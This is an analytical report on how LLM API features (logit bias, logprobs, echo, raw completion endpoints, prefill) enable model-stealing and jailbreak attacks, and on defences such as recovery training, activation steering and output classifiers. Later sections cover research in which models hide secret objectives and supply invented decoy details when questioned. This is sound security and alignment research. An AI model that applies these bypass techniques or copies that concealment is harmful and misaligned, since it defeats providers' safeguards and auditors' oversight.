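Carlini and colleagues reported their attack to OpenAI in December 2023. On 3 March 2024, OpenAI changed its API so that logit bias still affected which token the model wrote, but no longer affected the list of top logprobs. In the worked example, the bias of 14 would still make the model write $i$ about 55% of the time, but the list would show $r$ at −0.105, as if there were no bias, and would not include $i$. The derivation needs a reported number that contains $z_i$, and the list no longer provides one.

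Limiting the size of the bias would have been a weaker defence. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could recover logprobs even if the API returned only the top one and allowed no bias except −1. Lowering a hidden token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the attacker can calculate the hidden token's probability from the size of the increase. In the toy model, a bias of −1 on "roof" raises "mat" from 84.4% to 86.7%, so "roof" must have had a probability of 4.2%. The method is imprecise for rare tokens, though. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the top token's logprob would change by less than 0.000001, so a little noise would hide the change.

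OpenAI's change blocks this method too, but an attacker can still learn something from the text of the reply. At temperature zero, the model writes whichever token has the highest logit after the bias. In the worked example, it switches from $r$ to $i$ when the bias exceeds 13.71, and an attacker can find that point by repeatedly halving the range. Biases of 50 and 25 produce $i$ and a bias of 12.5 produces $r$, so the switch lies between 12.5 and 25. After nine queries, the attacker has narrowed it to between 13.67 and 13.87. For a range of $B$ and an error of $\varepsilon$, the search takes about $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ queries.

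Carlini and colleagues made this faster by biasing many tokens at once. If the model then writes token $k$, the attacker learns that $z_k + b_k$ is at least as large as $z_j + b_j$ for every other token $j$, so one reply narrows the possible values of many logits.

| Method | Needs logprobs | Queries per logit | Precision in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token, top five logprobs | Yes | 0.25 | 23.0 |
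| Bias of −1, top logprob only | Yes | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Halving the range, one token at a time | No | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Best method with many tokens at once | No | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best method without logprobs needs about 15 times as many queries as the reference method and is less precise. Carlini and colleagues calculate, under simplified assumptions about the logits, that any method would need at least about half as many queries as theirs. So OpenAI's change made stealing a layer more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

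The change affected jailbreak searches similarly. Hayase and colleagues note that, as of May 2024, attackers could still infer hidden logprobs by binary search, at a much higher cost. The change does not affect a search that starts with the target word already on the list.

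## What does a raw completion endpoint allow that a chat endpoint does not?

Logprobs and logit bias concern a model's output, while a raw completion endpoint lets the customer control its entire input, including the parts that a chat endpoint's server would normally add.

Anthropic's guide to moving from its old Text Completions API to its chat endpoint, the Messages API, shows one short conversation in both formats. A user says hello, Claude offers to help, and the user asks about glycolysis. For the Messages API, the developer sends a list of three items, each with a role and a text. For Text Completions, the developer sends a single string, with the label "Human" before each of the user's messages and "Assistant" before Claude's. The string ends with one more "Assistant" label, and Claude continues from there.

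If the developer types "Hello, my name is" after that last label, Claude continues with its name, so a developer who controls the string can prefill Claude's reply. The developer can also fabricate earlier turns, because they typed Claude's offer of help themselves and could have typed anything else there. If the endpoint doesn't check the format, they can also leave out the labels, and the model then continues plain text instead of a conversation.

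Leaving out the chat template could weaken refusal, because chat models learn to refuse in conversations that follow the template. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that most well-aligned models refused again when the tokens that open an assistant turn were inserted into a harmful reply. If those tokens help trigger refusal, models should refuse less often without them, though the experiment didn't test this.

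### OpenAI's completion models

OpenAI introduced its Completions API in June 2020, almost three years before its chat endpoint. The Completions API served two kinds of model. Base models, such as davinci, only continued text and had no refusal training. Instruction-tuned models, such as text-davinci-003, were trained to follow requests but had no chat template.

Without a template, nothing in the string marks where the request ends and the reply begins. The server can't distinguish a prefill from the end of an ordinary prompt, so it can't block prefill on such a model without breaking normal use.

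The open-weight base models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to most harmful instructions. The risk from OpenAI's base models is inferred from results like these. It also depends on how much the models know, so base versions of GPT-3 would be far less useful to an attacker than a base version of a current model.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* labeled the Completions API "legacy" and said OpenAI planned no new models for it. The chat endpoint already accounted for 97% of GPT usage through the API. OpenAI said that structured messages often gave better results and lowered the risk of prompt injection, because they keep a user's text separate from the developer's instructions.

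In January 2024, OpenAI replaced its older completion models with two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and an instruction-tuned one, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, *Deprecations*, gave 28 September 2026 as the last day for all three. By November 2026, the page no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, so they presumably closed on time. It didn't list the completion endpoint itself as deprecated.

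The earlier list also included gpt-3.5-turbo-completions and gpt-4-completions, both due to shut down on 23 October 2026. Their names suggest that OpenAI ran some chat models behind the raw endpoint, but the list doesn't include details of what they were or who could use them.

The main published attacks through this endpoint are LINT and the search for exact harmful strings by Hayase and colleagues. Both also used logprobs, so neither isolates the effect of controlling the string. LINT comes closest, with tests in which adding an agreeable opening doubled the success rate to 92% on text-davinci-003 but made no difference on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

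### Scoring a chosen text in one query

OpenAI's Completions API had an `echo` option that returned the prompt together with the reply. When a customer also asked for logprobs, the API returned them for the prompt's tokens too. The customer could therefore put any continuation at the end of the prompt and see how likely the model was to write it.

Scoring a chosen continuation takes only one query because the model computes a prediction at every position in its input. Adding up the logprobs of the continuation's tokens gives the logprob of the whole continuation.

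Suppose a customer asks the model that won't reveal film endings how a film ends, and adds "In the last scene" to the prompt as the start of the reply. With invented numbers, echo might return log probabilities of −9.2 for "In", −0.3 for "the", −1.1 for "last" and −0.2 for "scene". They sum to −10.8, so the model would open its reply with these four words about 0.002% of the time. The customer can also see that the first word accounts for most of this low probability, as the shallow-alignment hypothesis predicts.

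Top-k logprobs on a chat endpoint's reply would reveal much less, because the model would write a refusal and the customer would never see the probabilities of "the", "last" and "scene" after "In".

Echo with logprobs gives an attacker the full loss that GCG minimises, using one query per suffix and no logit bias. At that rate, 25,000 queries would be enough for 781 full rounds of PAL, the proxy-guided attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of 21. PAL's target was a chat model without echo, but the same reduction in queries would apply to a similar search on a completion model that offered it.

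Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for prompt tokens around September 2023, so they needed logit bias to reconstruct them. OpenAI's change of March 2024 then made that reconstruction much more expensive. Neither change affected an attacker who only wanted to write the start of the reply.

### Hand-written chat markup on Azure

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and for a time it let customers write GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat template themselves. In a March 2023 Microsoft blog post, *Working with GPT-4 and ChatGPT models on Azure (preview)*, Legenzoff (2023) told developers that the model also worked with the older text completions API if they wrote their prompts in Chat Markup Language (ChatML), the template OpenAI had trained it on. Rickard (2023) pointed out in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* that OpenAI's own API didn't expose ChatML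 when its chat endpoint launched that month.

Microsoft's guide to this feature, *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, includes a harmless example of a tax assistant. A single string contains the system message, a question about the filing deadline, a sample answer, and a second question about a refund. The developer wrote the sample answer to teach the model by example, so it is technically a fabricated assistant turn. The string could also end with the first few words of the assistant's next reply, which would be a prefill.

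This endpoint let users control the whole string sent to a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, but it supported only the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, called 0301, and never GPT-4. Requests for logprobs or echo returned an error, so an attacker could change the input freely but couldn't measure small improvements. None of the attacks covered so far used this endpoint, so the risk is inferred from how it works and from prefill attacks on open-weight models, where the user has the same control. Microsoft retired version 0301 for standard deployments in February 2025.

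Azure also offered OpenAI's completion models. Microsoft's *Model retirements* scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for retirement on 11 November 2025, and *Legacy models* gives the date 27 January 2025 for babbage-002 and davinci-002. As with OpenAI, the endpoint's documentation outlasted these models, and Microsoft still had it up in May 2026.

### Filtering special tokens

If a chat endpoint treated typed markers as real ones, a user could end their own message and start a false system message. Providers can prevent this when they convert text to tokens. Each marker is a single special token, and the tokenizer can be set to recognise it or not in a given text. Microsoft's sample code explicitly allows two markers, one that opens a message and one that closes it. A short greeting in ChatML, including the start of the assistant's turn, then becomes seven tokens, three of which are markers.

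Without that permission, the program can reject the text or split the typed characters into ordinary tokens, which lack the meaning the model learned for the marker. A chat server can do this to the customer's text and then add the real markers itself. Similarly, an early ChatML layout, reproduced by Rickard, represented a conversation as a list in which markers were separate objects and everything else was plain text.

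Azure's raw endpoint couldn't filter out special tokens because developers had to type them in their prompts. Microsoft advised developers to prevent their users from entering these tokens and to check that every prompt followed the format. Those measures protect an application from its users, but they don't stop a developer who is the attacker.

Filtering out markers also does not stop most of the attacks in this report. A prefill consists of ordinary words, so it contains no marker to remove. If a chat endpoint accepts assistant messages from the customer, the server itself puts genuine markers around a fabricated turn. An attacker can also imitate a change of speaker in ordinary words, as prefills written to look like system messages did on open-weight models, though the same words might work less well in a user's message. When an attacker leaves out the template, the server would have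 to check the whole format to detect the missing markers.

### Anthropic's Text Completions API

Anthropic checked the format of Text Completions prompts. According to Anthropic's *Legacy API*, the first turn had to be a "Human" turn and the last an "Assistant" turn. A prompt that contained only "Hello, world" returned an error, and so did one with a single line break before "Assistant" instead of two. The server silently fixed a few smaller mistakes, such as a space after the final label.

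Customers could therefore use prefill and fabricated turns but couldn't leave out the labels, so this was only partly a raw endpoint.

| | Ordinary chat endpoint | Azure's ChatML endpoint for GPT-3.5 | Anthropic's Text Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Only if the provider supports it | Yes | Yes |
| Fabricated turns | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving out the template | No | Probably, since Microsoft asked developers to check the format | No |

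The labels were ordinary words, so they were harder to filter than special tokens. If an application pasted a user's message into the string unchanged, the user could try to start a new turn by typing a label. A filter that removed every label would also damage harmless text, such as a transcript with a speaker called "Human".

Customers who moved to the Messages API could still use prefill. Anthropic's guide explained how to do it in the new format, under the heading "Putting words in Claude's mouth". From 8 October 2024, the new API was looser than the old one in one respect, because Anthropic no longer required a conversation to start with a user message.

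The old endpoint has probably stopped working for every model, although Anthropic doesn't say so. The Claude 3 models of 2024 were available only through the Messages API, according to Anthropic's *Upgrading to the Messages API*. A developer who sent Claude 3 Haiku a string in the old format through Amazon's cloud got an error, quoted in the Amazon help forum question *claude-3-haiku-20240307 is not supported on this API* (2024). According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company announced in September 2024 that it was deprecating the Claude 1 models, and it retired Claude 2.0 and 2.1 on 21 July 2025, which left no older generation to use the endpoint.

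Anthropic removed Text Completions from its Python software development kit (SDK), a library for calling the API, in version 1.0, released on 20 August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. This doesn't close the endpoint, because developers can still send the request directly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Create a Text Completion* still listed the call in TypeScript, Go, Java and Ruby, and as a plain web request.

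The same reference marks the endpoint as deprecated and incompatible with future models. Yet Anthropic also lists current models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 among the values a request can name, though the list may simply be shared with the Messages API. The sample request uses Claude 2.1, which had been retired for more than a year. Anthropic then released a new API version on 21 October 2026, but the changes in its *API versions* don't mention Text Completions. It released new major versions of its other SDKs the same day, without saying in the release notes whether they keep the call. A test request to each listed model would show whether any still respond through the endpoint.

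## Can a model be protected while its API keeps these features?

Removing a feature is the simplest way to prevent its misuse. A provider that wants to keep prefill or logprobs can train the model to refuse even after a compliant opening, monitor requests and replies, or make the returned logprobs less useful. Training and monitoring have both worked well against standard prefills on small open-weight models, with some exceptions. It is much less clear how well they would work against an attacker who knew about the defence and wrote prefills to defeat it.

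### Training a model to return to refusal

Ordinary refusal training rarely includes a reply that starts agreeably and then refuses. Recovery training, which Qi and colleagues proposed, adds such replies. For the model that won't reveal film endings, a training example might begin "In the last scene" and continue with "I can't tell you how it ends". The developer trains the model only on the second part, so it doesn't learn to write the opening itself. If $x$ is the request, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ the opening and $r$ the refusal, the loss is

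$$L = -\sum_t \ln P(r_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}, r_{<t})$$

A model trained to refuse after the same compliant opening every time might learn to refuse only after that phrase, so *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a new opening for each request at every training step. It also trains the model to keep answering benign requests as it did before, since the model could otherwise lower the loss by refusing everything. This recovery training is only one part of the method, which mainly aims to stop people from editing refusal out of an open-weight model.

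*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) uses the model's own behaviour without a prefill as the training target. Without a prefill, the model almost always gives a refusal word the highest probability at the start of its reply. The training pushes it towards those same probabilities at each position in the prefill, so that it can start refusing at any point.

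They trained on the 23 kinds of prefill from the study by Struppek and colleagues and tested on 50 new pairs of requests and prefills. Before training, a prefill raised the compliance rate by 52 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 points on Gemma 3 27B. After training, a prefill did not raise the rate on either model. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%.

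This is the best published result for training against prefill, but the test was small. Even zero successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%. The measure also counts only the extra compliance the prefill causes, so a model that complied equally often with and without a prefill would score zero too.

### Several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to make refusal harder to switch off. They start from the finding that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal, so that removing this direction makes the model comply. Their training runs for ten rounds. Each round finds a new refusal direction, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. If the directions found so far span the columns of $Q$, the training replaces each activation $h$ on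 harmful requests with

$$h - QQ^\top h$$

The model should end up with several separate ways to refuse. On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%.

Coalson and Hong didn't train on prefills, but they tested prefills made of the first 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens of an affirmative opening on 200 harmful requests. Across five models and all five lengths, the attacks' average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7% after training. The two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 14B stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama 3 8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. Without Llama 3 8B, the average after training would be about 6%.

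Llama 3 8B was also the most robust of the five trained models against attacks that change only the prompt, which had an average success rate of 0.5%. A developer who tested only such attacks would have picked it as the safest model and missed its weakness to prefills. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefills.

The training hardly affected general ability, lowering average accuracy on six standard tests by at most 0.9 percentage points. However, some models more often refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama 2 7B answered 72% of these before the training and 46% after, while Gemma 2 9B went from 100% to 76%. The training data included other requests from the same collection, so the drop could be larger on requests unlike those in the training data.

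### Checking an answer before giving it

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow a procedure called Answer-Then-Check. The model first writes a short summary of its planned answer, then compares the summary with a safety policy, and then writes the reply the user sees. Checking the answer should be easier than checking the request, because a disguised request can look harmless even when the answer to it is plainly harmful.

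The procedure moderately reduces accuracy and speed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge tests fell from 61.9% to 59.8%. On Qwen2.5 7B, a set of mathematics problems took 77 seconds instead of 58. A variant that skips the check on ordinary questions took 62 seconds.

Cao and colleagues report that the trained models also resisted a prefill attack better than the originals. But the model writes the check itself, so a prefill could skip or imitate it, as Struppek and colleagues did with the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. A provider could reduce this risk by running the check first and adding the customer's prefill only if the request passes.

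### Attacks aimed at the trained models

A defence can do well against existing attacks because those attacks were designed for undefended models. Adaptive tests address this by optimising the attack against the defended model.

Coalson and Hong did this with three attacks on the prompt, including GCG. On the original five models, GCG had succeeded on 17.5% to 59.5% of requests. When they ran it again on each trained model, it succeeded on 1% to 3%. They also tried up to 7,200 random misspellings and other small variations of each request. The success rate of this attack fell from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B.

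A model that resists GCG should also be better at resisting searches guided by logprobs, which optimise a similar score with less information. But an attack using a different prompt template still succeeded against R2D2, the model trained against GCG suffixes.

Cao and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. The attack's success rate fell from 42% to 10% after they trained Llama on written examples of the check, and to 0.3% when they used reinforcement learning instead. Those figures come from a judge not used in the training. Llama Guard, a classifier they had used to reward the model, gave higher rates of 74%, 30% and 3%.

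All of these adaptive attacks change the request. Neither Coalson and Hong nor Gautam and colleagues report an attack that optimises the prefill against the trained model. Li and colleagues' results on DeepSeek and Gemini suggest that optimising the prefill could make a large difference, so the low success rates of fixed prefills on trained models are best read as lower limits on the risk.

### Monitors that read the request

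A prefill can't hide a harmful request from a monitor that reads the model's activations before the reply begins. The model computes those activations before it reaches the prefill, so the monitor's score is the same with or without one.

Some of Gautam and colleagues' training methods are meant to make the model's activations over the request match those it has without the attack. Under a prefill attack these activations already match, so this objective gave the model nothing to learn. After training with two of these methods, the attack still raised compliance on Llama 3.1 8B by 50 and 46 points. On Gemma 3 27B, one of them increased the attack's effect from 36 to 80 points.

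Kwon's probe showed that the harm signal over the request can be strong even when the model complies. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, also tracked the harm and refusal signals through the prefill and into the reply. Both weakened as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen on benign requests, while the harm signal was still above it.

J-Anchor uses the early signals to restore the later ones, without changing the model's weights:

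1. Just before the reply begins, it measures how strongly the activations point towards refusal words such as "sorry" and harm words such as "illegal". It expresses both as standard deviations above the average for benign requests.
2. If the larger score, averaged over three layers, exceeds 0.75, the defence switches on. Otherwise the model replies as usual.
3. During the prefill and the reply, it strengthens the refusal signal whenever it falls too low.

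The target for the refusal signal is

$$z^* = \rho \cdot \max(z_{\text{refusal}}, z_{\text{harm}})$$

where $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. Suppose a request scores 1.5 for refusal and 2 for harm. With $\rho = 3$, the target is 6. If the refusal signal drops to 0.2 during the prefill, J-Anchor adds about 5.8 to it.

Yang and colleagues tested a short fixed opening and a 500-token prefill taken from the answers of a model modified not to refuse. The table gives attack success rates on 313 harmful requests and the share of 250 harmless requests that the target model refused.

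| Model | Short prefill, without / with J-Anchor | 500-token prefill, without / with | Harmless requests refused, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% / 1.0% | 90.4% / 0.3% | 7.6% / 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% / 0.0% | 92.3% / 0.0% | 12.0% / 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% / 0.3% | 91.7% / 0.0% | 6.0% / 6.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% / 3.8% | 90.7% / 11.5% | 4.0% / 5.6% |

These are large improvements, and scores on two sets of 100 mathematics problems changed by no more than three points. The Gemma result needs some caution, though, because strengthening random directions instead of refusal directions also cut the attack's success rate to 0.3%. On Llama, random directions cut it only to 49.5% with the short prefill and 80.5% with the long one. Simply disturbing Gemma may be enough to stop the attack, perhaps because its replies stop making sense. Brugere and colleagues warn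 that a harm judge counts evasive or garbled replies as safe, so a broken model can appear well defended.

The main alternative is Any-Depth Alignment, from Zhang, Estornell and colleagues. Every 25 tokens, it inserts the tokens that open an assistant turn and stops the reply if it detects a refusal signal. One version, which reads that signal with a trained probe, limited the success rate of the 500-token prefill to between 0% and 8.9% on the same four models.

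Whether the probe version refuses more harmless requests than J-Anchor depends on the judge. In Yang and colleagues' main results, it appears to refuse far more, including 40.8% on Qwen3.5. When they used DeepSeek-Flash as the judge, it refused fewer than J-Anchor on all four models, including 4.8% on Qwen3.5, compared with 6.8% for J-Anchor. J-Anchor's clearer advantage is in mathematics. On one set of problems, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 94% to 86% with the probe version, compared with 92% for J-Anchor.

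Yang and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat J-Anchor. The switch that activates the defence is an obvious target because it stays off when both early scores are low. An attacker could disguise the request to lower both scores, then add a prefill. This is a realistic threat because combining a prompt template with a prefill worked better on Claude than using either alone.

Yang and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only when there was no prefill, so it's also unclear how often J-Anchor would interrupt a reply that a customer had started for a legitimate reason.

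### Classifiers that read the reply

An output classifier works independently of the model's own refusal, so it can stop harmful instructions even when a prefill has led the model to write them.

Anthropic published results for such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. It combines a classifier that reads the request with one that reads the reply as the model writes it. On 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a model, it cut the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. These figures cover both classifiers together, so they don't show how much the output classifier would block alone.

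Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system through a chat page. Four participants got past its defenses on all eight test questions. A chat page doesn't offer prefill, so this demanding, adaptive test did not measure how well the classifiers handle prefill attacks. In 2026, Anthropic described a newer version that reads each reply together with the preceding conversation. The older output classifier had judged replies in isolation, so attackers could disguise harmful content to look harmless out of context.

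Other classifiers can be much weaker. Cao and colleagues put Llama Guard behind Llama 3.1 8B and attacked the pair with PAIR. The filter lowered the success rate only from 42% to 23%, according to an independent judge. When they used Llama Guard as the judge, it classified 49% of the attacks as successful, even though it had already filtered the replies. Presumably it was given the disguised request when filtering and the original one when judging.

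A provider that offers prefill should also give the classifier the whole reply, including the part the customer wrote. Otherwise an attacker could put the revealing words in the prefill and have the model supply only details that look harmless alone. JULI, the attack that used Gemini's logprobs, makes this worse by requesting one token per call, so a classifier that checks only new text would get only one token at a time. JULI also picks from the returned list of likely tokens, so the token the attacker uses may not be the one the classifier checked.

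### Making the returned numbers less useful

Adding noise to logprobs, rounding them, or returning fewer of them reduces what an attacker can learn. These changes also reduce what honest users can learn, and attackers are often better able to work around them.

Suppose a provider adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every logprob. An attacker who wants to know which of two prompts is better can query each one $n$ times and compare the averages. If the true difference is $\Delta$, being right 95% of the time takes about

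$$n = 5.4\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

readings of each prompt. With noise of 0.5, a difference of 0.1 takes about 135 readings of each. But a difference of 1.1, like the first improvement in the film example, shows up correctly 94% of the time with a single reading. Noise therefore slows the search most when it is making small gains.

An honest user who reads each answer once has no such remedy. With the same noise, the API would report a true probability of 60% as somewhere between 36% and 99% about two thirds of the time. The reported probability would then be nearly useless for deciding which answers a person should review.

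Rounding has a similar problem. If the provider rounds logprobs to whole numbers, probabilities of 60% and 61% appear as 37% and 100%, yet the attacker in the film example would still see an improvement, because −9.2 and −8.1 round to −9 and −8. Rounding to one decimal place changes a probability by at most about 5% of its value, but hides only small improvements from the attacker. If the logprobs vary between identical queries before rounding, as GPT-4 Turbo's did, the attacker can recover some of the lost precision by averaging the results of repeated queries.

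Shortening the list hinders some attacks more than others. Using logit bias to recover all the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries with a list of 5, but would take about 5,300 with a list of 20 and 100,000 with a list of 2. In a random search, the list's length doesn't matter once the target word is on it. If the API returns only the most likely token, the attacker can't see the target's probability until the search has almost succeeded, but can still watch the probability of the refusal word fall. This limit would also prevent honest users from comparing the two most likely answers.

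| Change | Cost to the attacker | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.5 | 135 readings per prompt to see a gain of 0.1, but about one for a gain of 1.1 | A 60% probability may appear as 36% or 99% |
| Rounding to one decimal place | Small gains disappear unless the attacker averages many readings | An error of up to about 5% of the probability |
| List of 5 instead of 20 | About 5 times as many queries to recover all logits, and none extra if the target is already listed | No probabilities for less likely answers |
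| Logit bias no longer affects logprobs | About 15 times as many queries per hidden logit | None for users who need only one of the features |

Separating logit bias from logprobs, as OpenAI did in March 2024, gives the best trade-off between protecting the model and keeping the features useful. Carlini and colleagues measured the factor of 15 in experiments, while the other figures in the table are calculated. A provider could go further and reject any request that uses both features. A customer who wants to compare "yes" with "no" would lose little, because the difference between their logprobs is the same without a bias, as long as both words are on the list of logprobs the API returns.

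None of these changes limits prefill, which can undo some of their benefit. For example, an agreeable opening helped LINT when the list was short. So a provider that offers both features can't judge whether its logprobs are safe by testing them without prefill.

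## What legitimate work depends on these features?

Closing a feature also takes it away from customers who use it for ordinary work, and it can help them a lot. In late 2023, Claude 2.1 could read about 500 pages at once, but scored only 27% in a test of finding one sentence in a text that long. According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, starting the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised the score to 98%.

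An outside tester put a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a collection of essays about startups. When asked about fun things to do in the city, Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays didn't contain the answer. Anthropic suspected that training against unsupported claims had made the model less likely to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. Claude found sentences that belonged in the document without a prefill, so most users probably gained much less than the headline figure.

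Prefill helped here for the same reason that it helps in a jailbreak.

### Formats, confidence and fixed answers

Most uses of prefill were more mundane. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a user asks for a product's name, size, price and colour in JSON, a format that programs can read. Without a prefill, Claude adds an introduction and a closing list that a program would have to remove. Prefilling an opening curly bracket makes Claude write only the data.

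Logprobs help a customer decide which answers to trust. Suppose a customer's program sorts 1,000 emails into "billing" and "technical". The model gives its chosen label a probability of 98% on 800 emails and 70% on the other 200. If those probabilities are accurate, it mislabels 16 emails in the first group and 60 in the second. A person who checks only the 200 uncertain emails will catch 60 of the 76 errors, compared with about 15 if they check 200 at random. The advantage disappears if the model is just as confident when it is wrong, so the customer should first test the probabilities on emails that people have already labelled.

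Logit bias can restrict an answer to a fixed set. Suppose a customer asks a model whether an email is a complaint, and the first token would be "Yes" 60% of the time, "No" 20%, and something else 20%. The customer adds 100 to the logits of "Yes" and "No" and limits the reply to one token. The model now outputs "Yes" 75% of the time and "No" 25%. "Yes" is still three times as likely as "No", but every reply is valid, up from 80%. This doesn't work well for labels of several tokens, because the same biases apply at every position.

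### How well structured outputs replace them

Structured outputs handle fixed formats and fixed answers better than logit bias does. The customer sends a schema, which lists the fields the reply must contain and the values each field may take. The server rules out any token that would break the schema, a method called constrained decoding. This works like a logit bias that the server recalculates at every position, so the fixed answers can be any length.

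Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises replies that always follow a given schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a 2024 version of GPT-4o followed complex schemas 100% of the time with the feature, while an older GPT-4 model did so less than 40% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the newer model, which OpenAI had also trained to understand schemas better. Replies in a valid format can still contain incorrect values, and attackers can exploit constrained output.

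Structured outputs don't replace logprobs, because they return an answer without its probability. An API that returns logprobs gives that probability in one reply. Without logprobs, a customer can estimate it by asking the same question many times, but estimating a true value of 70% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 84 replies.

For customers whose prefills no longer work, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests a replacement for each common use.

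| Use of prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing a format or choosing a label | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only listed values |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt, with any remaining introduction removed afterwards |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | A clear request, because newer models refuse more appropriately |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply stopped and asks for the rest, or a retry |
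| Refreshing context in a long conversation | A reminder in a user message, or context supplied through tools |

Anthropic says most uses no longer need prefill, which seems plausible for ordinary customers. But of the replacements, only structured outputs come with a guarantee. The others depend on the model following an instruction, and Anthropic gives no success rates for them. Customers probably lose most when they need to continue an interrupted reply. With a prefill, the model continues from the exact token where the text stopped, whereas a model that starts a new reply may repeat or reword part of the old one.

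### Getting a model to reveal a hidden objective

Safety researchers use prefill to put a model into a state it would rarely reach by itself, and instructions in a prompt are a poor substitute. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested whether inserted text could get a model to reveal an objective it had been told to hide.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a secret second one. In one test, the model booked flights for conference visitors while secretly favouring American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In another, it tutored a student while trying to get the student's email address. The researchers then questioned the model about its objectives. They split each secret objective into three details, repeated the questioning ten times per transcript, and counted a detail as revealed only if it came up at least five times.

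They also tried two ways of inserting an admission. In the first, they fabricated an earlier turn in which the model admitted to having a secret objective, then asked what it was. In the second, they used a prefill that made the same admission and broke off after "My secret objective is". OpenAI's API didn't support prefill, so they tested that method on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Share of the secret details revealed | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
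|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0% | Up to 40% |
| Fabricated turn | 0% | Up to 71% |
| Prefill | Not possible | 100% |

Prefill was clearly the stronger method on Claude. With prefill, the model continues a reply that already begins with a confession, whereas after a fabricated turn it starts a new reply and can still deny everything. But Claude also revealed more than GPT-4.1 without any inserted text, so prefill might have worked less well on GPT-4.1.

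The study mainly aimed to test a different method, self-report fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. Afterwards, questioning alone revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. The natural comparison was with prefill on the same model, but OpenAI offered fine-tuning without prefill, and Anthropic's API offered prefill without fine-tuning. The study therefore can't show which method works better. An open-weight model would allow both methods, but testing them there wouldn't show which works better on GPT-4.1 or Claude.

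Prefill was also seriously weakened by decoys. When the researchers gave Claude an innocent second objective it could mention if questioned, the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks. Claude mentioned this decoy in almost every interrogation, often with invented details. Real auditors don't know the right answer in advance, so Li, Phuong and Tan suggest trusting details that recur across repeated interrogations. An auditor who followed that rule here would have accepted the decoy.

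Anthropic still lets customers place complete assistant messages earlier in a conversation, so outside researchers can use fabricated turns on its newest models, but not the stronger method.

### When a model recognises inserted text

Prefill experiments usually assume that the model treats the inserted text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested that assumption in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (June 2026).

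They used harmless preferences, so that refusal training wouldn't affect the results. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and asked each one in seven different wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way every time. Then they inserted text that favoured the other option, in one of three places:

- an unfinished passage of reasoning before the answer
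- the first 25 words or so of the answer, which is an ordinary prefill
- a complete earlier answer (a fabricated turn), followed by a request for a final choice

A model resisted if its final answer moved away from the inserted one. It detected the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it said that some of the text wasn't its own.

The researchers checked 75 model-provider combinations for prefill support, and only 23 passed. Eight models also had enough stable preferences: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, and the open-weight models Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models almost never detected the insertion. Even so, all eight were much more likely to abandon the inserted position when it went against their usual preference.

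Claude Opus 4.5 detected opposing text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never denied writing its own text. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions into its reasoning. Detection and resistance often occurred separately.

| Place of the inserted text (Claude Opus 4.5) | Detected it but followed it | Resisted it but didn't report it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
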